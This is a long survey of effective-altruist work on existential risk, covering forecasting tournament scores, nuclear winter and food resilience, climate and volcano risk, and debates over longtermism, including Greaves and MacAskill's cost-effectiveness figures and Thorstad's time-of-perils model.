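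The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts that could be scored by 2025. The clearest failure was on AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely and the experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Overall, they were about equally accurate, and the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Accuracy on these questions was also almost unrelated to how likely a person thought extinction was, so the scores don't show which column of the table to trust.

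The superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk from AI looks less credible now, because they badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. But most of them already expected human-level AI by the end of the century, and when the organisers told them to assume it would arrive by 2070, their estimate rose only to 1 per cent.

Small probabilities are hard to estimate reliably. In a parallel survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when they answered in percentages. The nuclear forecasts also seem inconsistent. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1.83 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, by 2050. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters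 about a nuclear catastrophe that killed at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts put the chance at 5 per cent and the superforecasters at 1 per cent. A far smaller disaster should be more likely, yet the superforecasters gave it about half the probability, and the deadline being five years earlier can hardly explain that. The two panels had different members, but the difference suggests that the exact figures are unreliable.

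### Nuclear war and food

Most of the people killed by a nuclear war would probably die of hunger. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that normally washes it out, and the soot could block sunlight for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature Food* that more than 5 billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. But in 2018 scientists at Los Alamos had modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cool the world much.

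The tournament's forecasters had the same dispute. Some expected even a small nuclear war to cause a catastrophic winter, and others doubted that a global one would. One team noted that many of the scientists who study nuclear winter have campaigned for arms control, but couldn't tell whether the campaigning had influenced the science or resulted from it.

Even Xia's worst case leaves about 3 billion people alive. Forecasters pointed out that the bombs would fall mostly on the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic. This is why Ord's figure is so low. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave four years after his book, Ord said there was no known scientific pathway by which a war with present arsenals would cause extinction. But he thought the risk had gone up, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and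 New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, could not be renewed when it ran out in February 2026. He expected stockpiles to grow again after decades of decline.

If famine would be the main cause of death, people can also reduce the danger by preparing to produce food without much sun. The engineer David Denkenberger founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) in 2017 to study how. Its researchers have looked at seaweed, sugar made from wood, protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, and moving hardy crops towards the equator. How much this would help depends heavily on whether countries would share the food after a war.

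Most people who work on preventing nuclear war work for governments and long-established think tanks. Open Philanthropy made an exception to its policy by giving about $3 million for research on nuclear winter. The MacArthur Foundation, which by Ord's account had supplied about 45 per cent of the field's funding, withdrew, and experts had to leave for other careers. By the neglectedness formula, a loss of that size makes the next dollar nearly twice as valuable. Longview Philanthropy, an EA-aligned adviser to large donors, responded with a fund for nuclear weapons policy, but the 2014 case for ruling out the field had still clearly weakened.

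### Climate change

80,000 Hours considers 2 to 4 degrees of warming most likely, and cites estimates that give a 10 per cent chance of more than 6 degrees and perhaps a 1 per cent chance of 9. It thinks that even 13 degrees would be unlikely to cause extinction directly. It therefore ranks nuclear war above climate change, although it considers a massive climate disaster about as likely as a nuclear war.

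In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord described two changes as good news because most of the existential risk from climate change lies in the worst cases. The world is no longer on the highest emissions path that climate scientists had modelled. Scientists have also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, though this rules out some of the best outcomes as well as some of the worst. When a reader raised less favourable evidence in the EA Forum discussion of the talk, the reply conceded that "mixed" might be a better summary, partly because of a long spell of unusually hot weather.

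Climate change ranked lower in large part because it was less neglected. Ord gives it the same 1 in 1,000 risk as nuclear war, but in 2014 donors were spending roughly ten times as much on climate change. If the two problems are equally tractable, an extra dollar does roughly a tenth as much good against climate change as against nuclear war. Governments and companies spend far more on climate change than donors do, which makes the difference even larger.

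The total can mislead, however, because little of that money goes to studying the worst outcomes. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that scientists had paid too little attention to warming above 3°C and to how it might cause societies to collapse through famine, migration and war. A donor could therefore find neglected work within a well-funded field. Effective altruists have mostly looked for such gaps in clean energy. Founders Pledge runs a climate fund, and Giving Green recommends charities that press for better policy and technology.

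### Asteroids and volcanoes

Asteroid defence is the one risk on which a government has largely done what early writers on extinction asked for. NASA was spending $4 million a year on it when David Morrison complained about the amount, and more than $100 million a year by the early 2020s. In 2022 the agency crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Matheny's argument for spending $20 billion on asteroid defence is weaker now that this work is under way, and effective altruists give very little to the subject.

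Ord thinks a supervolcano is a hundred times as likely as an asteroid to cause an existential catastrophe, but no volcano programme matches the scale of NASA's asteroid programme. In 2022 Michael Cassidy, a volcanologist at the University of Birmingham, and Lara Mani, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, put the chance of a very large eruption this century at 1 in 6. An eruption of that size would be much smaller than Ord's supervolcano, but it could still cool the climate and damage harvests around the world. Open Philanthropy's reason for setting volcanoes aside applied only to preventing eruptions. People can't do that, but they can watch volcanoes more closely and store food.

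### Studying weakness instead of hazards

Nuclear wars, eruptions and large asteroids would all darken the sky and ruin harvests, so ALLFED's research would help with any of them. This is the idea behind the systemic approach, which Beard and Torres call the third wave of research on existential risk. In 2018 Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas borrowed the distinction between hazard, exposure and vulnerability from the study of ordinary disasters. The number of people killed by an earthquake (the hazard), for example, also depends on how many live nearby (exposure) and how weak their buildings are (vulnerability). Researchers who list hazards tend to ask what could kill everyone, while those who study vulnerability ask which systems everybody depends on, such as food, power and trade, and how the failure of one would spread to others.

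Ord's table has no row for a weakness of this kind, but his book discusses "risk factors", which make other disasters more likely. He guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another this century. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times his figure for nuclear war itself. Rivalry between great powers could also lead to new bioweapons or a careless race to build AI, and the table spreads that danger across its other rows.

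The tournament gives another reason to doubt that the rows are separate. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Karger thinks participants may disagree about how fragile the world is in general. If so, some of what looks like expertise about viruses or machines is a general opinion about how well civilisation copes with shocks, which is what researchers into vulnerability want to examine.

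Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Kemp, at the Cambridge centre, went further in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field rested on a "techno-utopian approach" that combined transhumanism, total utilitarianism and longtermism. Few people in the world shared this outlook, they said, so a small group was deciding for everyone which disasters counted. They warned that if existential catastrophe is defined as the loss of a glorious future in space, people might accept dangerous measures, such as mass surveillance, to protect that future. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from theories about the ideal future, to pay more attention to vulnerability, and to let a wider public decide which risks to take. Cremer also wrote that some people had urged them not to publish, for fear of losing funding from effective altruists.

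Cremer and Kemp's description fits Bostrom's early papers but fits later work less well. 80,000 Hours argues for reducing extinction risk on behalf of people now alive, and the superforecasters, few of whom had ties to EA, also ranked AI first among causes of extinction. But Cremer and Kemp are right that value judgments come in before anyone estimates a probability. The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first when asked about events that would kill a tenth of humanity, and choosing between the two questions is partly a moral decision.

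Their remedy is harder to assess. The public put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 2 per cent, 27 times the superforecasters' figure, so a popular vote might well move money towards work on nuclear war. But the public's estimates of extinction depend so much on the wording of the question that a vote would be a poor way to measure risks. Public debate could still help to decide which losses matter most. Beard and Torres regard the different approaches as complementary, which seems right, because people who study vulnerability still need to know what the shocks are likely to be.

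Dividing the field by hazard works well when the remedy is specific. Telescopes that find asteroids don't help against viruses, and screening DNA orders requires knowledge of biology. The division works badly for measures that help a little with many dangers, such as food reserves and peace between great powers, because no single programme gets credit for all the benefits. By 2025 ALLFED had shrunk drastically, and the Cambridge centre and Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had also become smaller. All three work across hazards, which may have made them harder to fund, though each may also have had problems of its own.

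## Longtermism and the dispute over its calculations, from 2017

A ranking of dangers is useful only to donors who have already chosen existential risk over malaria or poverty. Until 2017, people who had made that choice had no good name for their outlook. They usually called themselves people interested in reducing existential risk. This was clumsy, and it was inaccurate because someone who thinks extinction is likely this century may want to prevent it only for the sake of people now alive, while someone who cares about the distant future may prefer to work on political institutions.

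While writing *The Precipice*, Toby Ord wanted a better term, so he and Joe Carlsmith began discussing alternatives with colleagues. In October 2017 MacAskill proposed "longtermism". He first defined it as the view that what matters most about our actions today is their effect on the very long-run future, but later renamed that view "strong longtermism". By his present definition, a longtermist thinks that making the distant future go better is one of today's main moral priorities, while a strong longtermist thinks it is the main one.

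The change was partly tactical. MacAskill guessed that most people would like the milder view, whereas even supporters of the strong one found it unintuitive. He pointed out that environmentalists call the environment important without claiming that nothing else matters as much. But the milder view also commits people to much less, since a government could accept it, spend a little more on preventing pandemics and otherwise carry on as before. Only strong longtermism implies that donors should usually pass over mosquito nets, and the dispute about the calculations is mostly about whether they should.

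### The case for strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) quantified the argument. Their claim covers the biggest decisions people face, such as how a society or a person should spend money when free to choose any cause, and which career to take up. They argue that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future begins about a hundred years from now. They judge options by what people can know when they decide. They don't deny that mosquito nets do a great deal of good.

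Greaves and MacAskill concede that the effects of actions often fade, or become impossible to predict, long before a thousand years have passed. They make an exception for actions taken when the world is about to settle into one of several conditions, each of which would last for an extremely long time. Extinction is one such condition, and permanent rule by a superintelligent AI system, or by a dictator who uses one, might be another. Changing the odds of which condition the world settles into affects everything that comes afterwards.

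The benefit then depends on how many people the future will contain. If humanity stays on Earth for 10,000 centuries, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, and 10 billion people live in each, there will be 10¹⁴ future people. If digital minds fill the Milky Way, there could be 10⁴⁵. Averages over such a range depend almost entirely on the largest numbers. Even a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and also test the argument with 10¹⁸ and the Earth-only figure of 10¹⁴.

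The table shows how many lives they think $100 would save, or add, in expectation.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Mosquito nets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

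In the pandemic row, Greaves and MacAskill use Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme but not their survey, and put the risk of extinction at 1 in 22,000. For AI, they assume a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe over the coming century and suppose that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent 1 per cent of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. That would reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000, or 1 in a trillion for each $100.

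Every row beats the nets if there will be 10¹⁸ future people, but with 10¹⁴, AI safety is the only work that both beats them and still needs funding. The argument therefore depends on the figures for AI if a reader won't rely on space settlement or digital minds, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for those figures. There is a wide margin for error, though. Even with 10¹⁴ people, $1 billion spent on AI safety would match the nets if it reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by just 1/400,000 of what it would otherwise be.

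The figures also reflect a time when little was spent on AI risk. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk, was spending less than $30 million a year on it. They called this neglect crucial to their argument and weren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's income went to such work. Greaves and Tarsney develop this point in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive one is true. A person could therefore accept everything in the table and still not know whether to keep funding the same work after the first trillion dollars.

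### Changing the moral theory

Greaves and MacAskill start with total utilitarianism and then ask which parts of it they can give up. They argue that risk aversion does not weaken the case for longtermism, because people who dislike risk have more reason to prevent catastrophes, and that giving extra weight to the badly off makes little difference.

Person-affecting views are harder to accommodate. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial claims about the value of creating people, so they turn to the risks from AI. If a machine or a dictator took permanent control, vast numbers of beings, including conscious AI systems, might live under that regime. The question would then be how well they lived rather than whether they existed, and most theories agree that it is better for lives to go well.

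This works only if somebody would exist to benefit. If the machines that took over felt nothing and kept no humans alive, the result would differ little from extinction, and a person-affecting view would give no reason to prevent it beyond the harm to people alive at the time. On the narrowest such views, populations made up of different individuals cannot be compared at all. Greaves and MacAskill reject those views as implausible, for much the same reason Parfit did in his energy example.

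Greaves and MacAskill also address people who think morality is about more than outcomes. They argue that when a very large amount of good is at stake, people ought to choose an option close to the best if it breaks no serious moral rule and requires only a comparatively small sacrifice. Ordinary morality already works this way in wartime, when people give up comforts and accept dangers that nobody could demand of them in peacetime. A donor choosing between two charities breaks no rule and sacrifices nothing extra by picking the one that helps the far future. Greaves and MacAskill don't extend the argument to atrocities, because rules against those may be close to absolute and there is nearly always another way to get the same benefit. They note that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

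Views that restrict the adding up of small benefits cause more trouble for strong longtermism. Funding AI safety gives each future person only a minute chance of a better life, while bed nets may save a child from a likely death. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a voter or a wartime soldier also gives each other person a minute expected benefit, and may still have a duty to act. They acknowledge in a note that neither example involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. In an essay written in 2021, Karri Heikkinen argues that this conflict is too deep for longtermists to remove by adjusting their own view, and that they would do better to argue directly against the views that restrict adding up. If so, strong longtermism holds under fewer theories than Greaves and MacAskill claimed.

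### Thorstad's model

Thorstad's objection to the biosecurity estimates, that continuing danger would cut the future short, applies to every existential risk. It challenges the apparently strong case for action based on Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century. Thorstad makes the general argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), which extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and in a journal article, *High risk, low reward* (2023).

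In the simplest version, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

The whole future is worth four centuries of human life if existential risk is 20 per cent a century, and nearly a thousand centuries if it is 0.1 per cent.

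Now suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks as they were.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*.
2. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* for the later ones, which comes to *v* ÷ *r*.
3. The gain is (*f* × *r*) × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*.

Because *r* cancels out, the gain from reducing this century's risk by a given fraction is the same whether the risk is high or low. If *r* is 20 per cent, reducing this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.1*v*. If *r* is 2 per cent, the chance rises by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50*v*, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. Removing this century's risk altogether would gain only one century's worth of value.

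The comparison is even worse for pessimists if they measure reductions in percentage points. Lowering the risk by one point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk starts at 20 per cent and 0.5*v* when it starts at 2 per cent.

Thorstad tried several assumptions that might restore the larger figures. Future centuries might be worth more than this one, because they will have more people living better lives. If value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as the present one, reducing this century's risk by a tenth gains 4.5*v* when the risk is 20 per cent. It gains almost 50,000*v* when the risk is 0.2 per cent, so growth helps optimists far more than pessimists. People might also lower the risk in every future century. If the risk is 20 per cent, lowering it by a tenth in every century is still worth only five-ninths of *v*, and lowering it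 by nine-tenths is worth 45*v*.

### A dangerous century followed by safe ones

The result changes completely if the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself before it has learned to control that power. Suppose the risk is *r* this century and a much lower *q* in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth *v* ÷ *q* instead of *v* ÷ *r*, and the gain from reducing the risk is

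*f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *q*.

With *f* = 0.1, *r* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.0001, that comes to 200*v*, compared with 0.1*v* under constant risk. The assumption about later centuries therefore changes the result by a factor of 2,000. In this version, a high current risk does strengthen the case for action, because doubling *r* doubles the gain.

The dangerous period also has to be short. The table shows the gain from reducing this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk stays at 20 per cent throughout that period.

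| Risk per century afterwards | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent daily chance of dying. The first faces this risk only for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so it makes sense to spend nearly everything on surviving until Monday. The second faces it for a year and will almost certainly die even if they survive the weekend, so they would do better to enjoy the time left.

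Even 0.1*v* is large, since it is worth a billion lives in a century that contains 10 billion. If the total risk stays at 20 per cent a century for ever, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that spending $1 billion on AI safety gains the equivalent of 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each. That is half the price of saving a life with nets. Under the same assumption, their $250 billion for pandemics saves a life for about $11 million, which is thousands of times the price with nets.

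Thorstad's argument does not by itself show that donors should fund malaria prevention instead, but it leaves little margin for error in the case for AI safety. On the Earthbound estimate, AI safety could be thousands of times less effective than Greaves and MacAskill guessed and still be a better use of money than bed nets. If existential risk remains constantly high, it would be a worse use of money than nets if it were less than half as effective as they guessed. Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, but he denies that it has such astronomical value that donors can ignore its cost.

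### Reasons to expect a safer era

A fall from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent is a large one, and Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for predicting it.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser. Ord compares it to an adolescent who may acquire patience, prudence and a sense of unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to support the 2,000-fold fall in risk that the calculation requires. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's population joined a united world, the number of people it cares about would grow 20-fold, and for India or China the increase would be only about sixfold. Even a 20-fold increase would make reducing the risk only 20 times as important to the people in charge. Patience on the scale required is no easier to acquire, since voters may throw out a government much more patient than they are.

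Leopold Aschenbrenner made an economic argument in 2020 that people should spend a growing share of their income on safety as they get richer, because another car or holiday adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. He showed that under some conditions the risk would rise for a while and then fall towards zero, a pattern economists had earlier predicted for pollution. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a safer era, but points out that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger. Pessimists mostly fear new technology, and safety research produces that too. For example, a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which pessimists complain they have never done.

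Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates that natural dangers make up only a tiny part of total existential risk. A superintelligent machine that could conquer the Earth could probably also conquer a few colonists on Mars. Distance might give some protection once people live around many stars, but they won't for thousands of years.

Readers of Thorstad's EA Forum post on the time of perils thought he was asking too much. One argued that a future population of 10²⁰ would be far harder to wipe out than today's 10¹⁰, and that engineers routinely make aircraft and computers thousands of times more reliable. Thorstad encouraged this reader to build the idea into a model, but doubted that population growth alone would reverse his results. Another reader argued that every possible history looks odd. Humanity has survived too long for the risk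 to have always been high, so if it is high now, something unusual has already happened, and a return to safety seems no stranger than permanent danger. This reader doubted that someone waking from a frozen sleep in the 41st century would expect the world to be as dangerous as it is today.

Someone replied that the example leaves out the cases in which nobody is left to wake up, which seems right. Survivors of a dangerous period will tend to find the world safer than people should have expected beforehand. The reader also conceded overlooking the possibility that risk rises and falls repeatedly. Still, Thorstad has shown only that the arguments for a safer era are weak, which is not evidence that such an era won't come.

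The best candidate is AI, which Thorstad set aside for lack of space. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an EA Forum post replying to him, argues that superintelligence is a danger people face once. Either nobody can build it, or people build it and survive, or they build it and do not survive. If they survived, that danger would be over, whereas the danger from asteroids continues.

Ending AI risk after this century would not be enough to produce the larger figures. If Ord's other dangers stayed the same, a risk of about 9 per cent a century would remain, and reducing this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth would gain roughly 0.2*v*. The larger figures also require protection from those other dangers, which the post suggests a friendly superintelligence might provide. Such a system would have to be able to stop anyone on Earth from making a virus. It is the technology most likely to end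 the time of perils, but Greaves and MacAskill fear that a dictator would use a system with those powers to rule for ever.

### Tiny probabilities

Someone who judges by expected value cannot ignore the safer era, even if they share Thorstad's doubts about it. If they give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance, they must still add 0.001 × 200*v* = 0.2*v* to the original 0.1*v*, so two-thirds of the value comes from a possibility they think is almost certainly false. If the safer era might include settling the galaxy, that share becomes overwhelming.

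This willingness to pursue tiny chances of enormous gains is a form of the fanaticism that troubled Beckstead in 2013. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate it with a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. Most people think it is at least permissible to save the thousand.

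It is surprisingly hard to find a principle that permits this. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas studied sequences of gambles in which each offers a slightly smaller chance of a much bigger prize than the one before. Suppose a sequence starts with a certain rescue, and each step multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the number of lives saved by ten. Each step looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 steps the chance has fallen to 1 in a trillion. Anyone who accepts every step, and thinks "better than" carries over from step to step, must prefer the last gamble to the certain rescue.

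To avoid that conclusion, a person must at some step turn down a prize, however large, to avoid a minute drop in the chance of winning. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. They show that it leads to extreme caution in some cases, and in others makes the right choice depend on events in distant places that the choice cannot affect.

Greaves and MacAskill also reply that longtermists don't need such small probabilities. People wear helmets and seat belts to guard against risks of one in a million, about the chance of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and they don't consider it fanatical to act on a chance of that size. An individual who gives $10,000 has a chance of only 1 in 10 billion. They accept that this might be a problem for individuals, though they are inclined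 to distrust intuitions about such small numbers.

This answers part of the objection. The chance of preventing a catastrophe may well be ordinary, but the size of the benefit also depends on what happens afterwards, and most of the 10²⁴ future people come from unlikely scenarios involving space or digital minds. Someone who wants to avoid fanaticism could ignore those scenarios and still fund AI safety, based on the estimate that assumes people stay on Earth. On that estimate, pandemic prevention is slightly less cost-effective than nets, and searching for asteroids is far less so. Greaves and MacAskill list fanaticism among the weakest points in their case.

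### Not knowing what will help

Another weak point on their list is what philosophers call cluelessness. Even a trip to the shops can change who will be alive in a thousand years, much as Parfit's energy policies would, and one of those people may be a tyrant. But nobody has any reason to think shopping is more likely than staying at home to produce a tyrant, so the possibilities cancel in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill think money for AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and it seems to them too pessimistic to assume that "success is no more likely than counterproductivity".

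Their hardest example concerns people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. They would probably not have thought of promoting science, and might instead have spread Christianity, perhaps by force. Modern longtermists may be overlooking something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a sensible person can allow for unknown possibilities when setting probabilities, and that a decision can be reasonable given what someone knew even if later generations disapprove of it. This reply defends the rationality of the medieval choice but does not show that the choice would have helped the distant future.

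The history of AI safety makes the objection stronger than it was in 2021. Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI to reduce risk, and people who feared AI founded Anthropic. Critics think both decisions sped up the race to build advanced AI. If a donor believes that a grant has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if success were certain. That is still enough if the grant would otherwise beat the alternatives by a factor of thousands. But if the donor can say only that the chance of lowering the risk is between 45 and 65 per cent, the expected effect is harmful at the low end of the range and helpful at the high end, so the donor can't use expected value to decide whether to make the grant.

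Greaves and MacAskill don't think any reasonable range of probabilities would be wide enough to overturn their conclusion, though they are less confident about this than about their reply to people who use exact probabilities. A range that includes 50 per cent does not seem unreasonable for a grant to an AI company, but it is much less reasonable for a stockpile of masks. Cluelessness therefore counts against some longtermist projects more than others. It gives no automatic advantage to bed nets, since the children they save will also affect the future in unknown ways.

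A person may also prefer known odds to unknown ones. Most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Greaves and MacAskill consider this preference irrational. They add that an altruist who has this preference should care about uncertainty in how the world turns out, not about uncertainty in their own contribution. The chance of extinction is already very uncertain, and preparing for pandemics need not make it more uncertain.

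If no present project seems trustworthy, a society could pay for research into what would help, or save its money until it knew more. Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 for each of the cities of Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and two centuries later the funds had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million respectively. Longtermists who expect superintelligence within ten years can't wait that long for savings to grow.

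### Discounting

A simple way to reject strong longtermism is to give future wellbeing less weight. Economists discount future money for several reasons unrelated to ethics, such as the expectation that people will be richer and need it less. The dispute is over pure time preference, which gives a benefit less weight merely because it comes later.

Economists often discount the future at about 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate, one life today counts the same as 3 million lives a thousand years from now. If the population stays constant, everything that happens more than a century from now counts the same as about 15 years of the present. Greaves and MacAskill agree that even a modest discount rate would defeat their argument, and they call a rate of zero nearly essential to it.

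Greaves and MacAskill defend a zero discount rate by pointing to a near-consensus among moral philosophers that there is no more reason to discount people for being distant in time than for being distant in space. Economists agree less, and in a survey of those with expertise on the subject, 38 per cent endorsed a zero rate. Some philosophers defend a small discount by analogy with families. People may favour their children over strangers, so perhaps each generation may favour the next one over later ones. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this kind of partiality would justify a rate high enough to matter.

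Thorstad points out that the risk of extinction already works like a discount rate, so opponents of longtermism may not need pure time preference. A benefit in a thousand years is worth less today because there may be nobody left to receive it. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity has about an 11 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years and about a 1 in 5 billion chance of surviving ten thousand. If the risk stays high, a person could care equally about everyone who will ever live and still put the present first.

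The dispute keeps returning to whether the danger will pass, but it has been good-tempered. Greaves and Thorstad edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Jacob Barrett, and invited both supporters and critics to contribute.

### Whether survival is good in itself

All these calculations treat *v* as positive. Sidgwick assumed that lives are happy on average, and most longtermists assume they will remain so. Some utilitarians are less sure, or think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Suppose the future contains 1,000 units of happiness and 50 of suffering. If the two count equally, the future is worth 950. If a unit of suffering counts 30 times as much as a unit of happiness, the future is worth 1,000 − 1,500 = −500, and a longer one would be worse. According to an EA Forum summary of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, someone who expects survival to be bad on balance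 might judge early extinction the lesser evil.

This does not mean that suffering-focused utilitarians should try to cause extinction. An attempt would cause terrible suffering and would probably fail, and nearly everyone else would rightly try to stop it. They have more reason to work on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. For example, a civilisation might create enormous numbers of conscious digital workers and give them no protection, or a cruel ruler might use AI to stay in power for ever. Greaves and MacAskill's argument about AI applies here whether or not the future is good, because making a large and lasting civilisation less cruel is an improvement even if it would be better for that civilisation never to exist.

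Suffering-focused donors and other longtermists can therefore both support AI safety while hoping for different outcomes. If unconscious machines replaced humanity, a total utilitarian would consider almost everything of value lost. A person who cares only about suffering might consider that less bad than a future in which people keep control of AI and fill the galaxy with miserable digital minds.

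MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, raised a related question about futures that are good but could be much better. He divides the value of the future into the chance of surviving this century without an existential catastrophe and how well things go if humanity does. The second quantity, which he calls flourishing, is a percentage of the best future that people could feasibly reach. He takes 80 per cent for survival and 10 per cent for flourishing as an illustration close to his own views:

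- The expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best feasible future.
- If survival were certain, it would be 1 × 0.1, or 10 per cent. The gain is 2 points.
- If flourishing were complete, it would be 0.8 × 1, or 80 per cent. The gain is 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

Raising flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe. MacAskill suggests working to stop a small group from seizing power with AI, giving AI systems good values as well as making them obedient, and settling how people will govern space and treat digital beings.

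*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement published by Forethought, the research group behind the series, gives a further reason to favour flourishing. People are most likely to prevent a catastrophe in a world that was close to having one, and such a world is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and 19 per cent flourishing, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and 1 per cent flourishing. Average flourishing is 10 per cent. But 95 per cent of preventable catastrophes are in the badly run world, so the average future saved is only 1.9 per cent as good as it could be, and saving it does about a fifth of the good that the 10 per cent average would suggest.

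According to the supplement, if a pandemic killed every person but spared other animals, another species would also more likely than not develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth remains habitable. On that view, the loss from extinction by pandemic is much smaller than Greaves and MacAskill supposed, at least if the new civilisation would be about as good as ours.

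MacAskill thinks flourishing is also more neglected, since most people will pay a lot to avoid dying but very little for a well-governed galaxy. That lack of demand also makes flourishing harder to improve. One company can stockpile masks, whereas rights for digital minds need laws, probably international ones, and may go against the interests of all current voters. The work may also take too long to pay off if superintelligence arrives within three years or so. For these reasons MacAskill claims only that flourishing is "in the same ballpark of priority" as survival. The EA Forum devoted a week to the idea in April 2026, as Tremlett (2026) announced in *Better Futures Highlight Week*.

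The factor of 36 depends on a particular view of value. MacAskill's 10 per cent for flourishing allows for futures that seem wonderful by present standards but fall far short of the best, which would be true if value kept growing with the number of stars that people put to good use. Someone who thinks that a few billion people living well for a million years would achieve most of what matters might put flourishing at 90 per cent. Making survival certain would then gain 18 points and perfecting the future only 8, so survival would again be the higher priority.

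## Whether the priority needs utilitarianism, from 2019

Most calculations about the far future are based on total wellbeing, so people who put existential risk first may do so simply because they are utilitarians. Surveys can test that explanation, but they can't settle whether the priority needs utilitarianism, because people who aren't utilitarians may have their own reasons to accept it.

### What effective altruists believe

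Researchers have surveyed effective altruists regularly since 2014. In 2019 Rethink Charity collected 2,987 responses to the EA Survey and kept the 2,513 from people who accepted EA's basic ideas and considered themselves effective altruists, however loosely. Of these, 80.7 per cent identified with consequentialism, especially utilitarianism.

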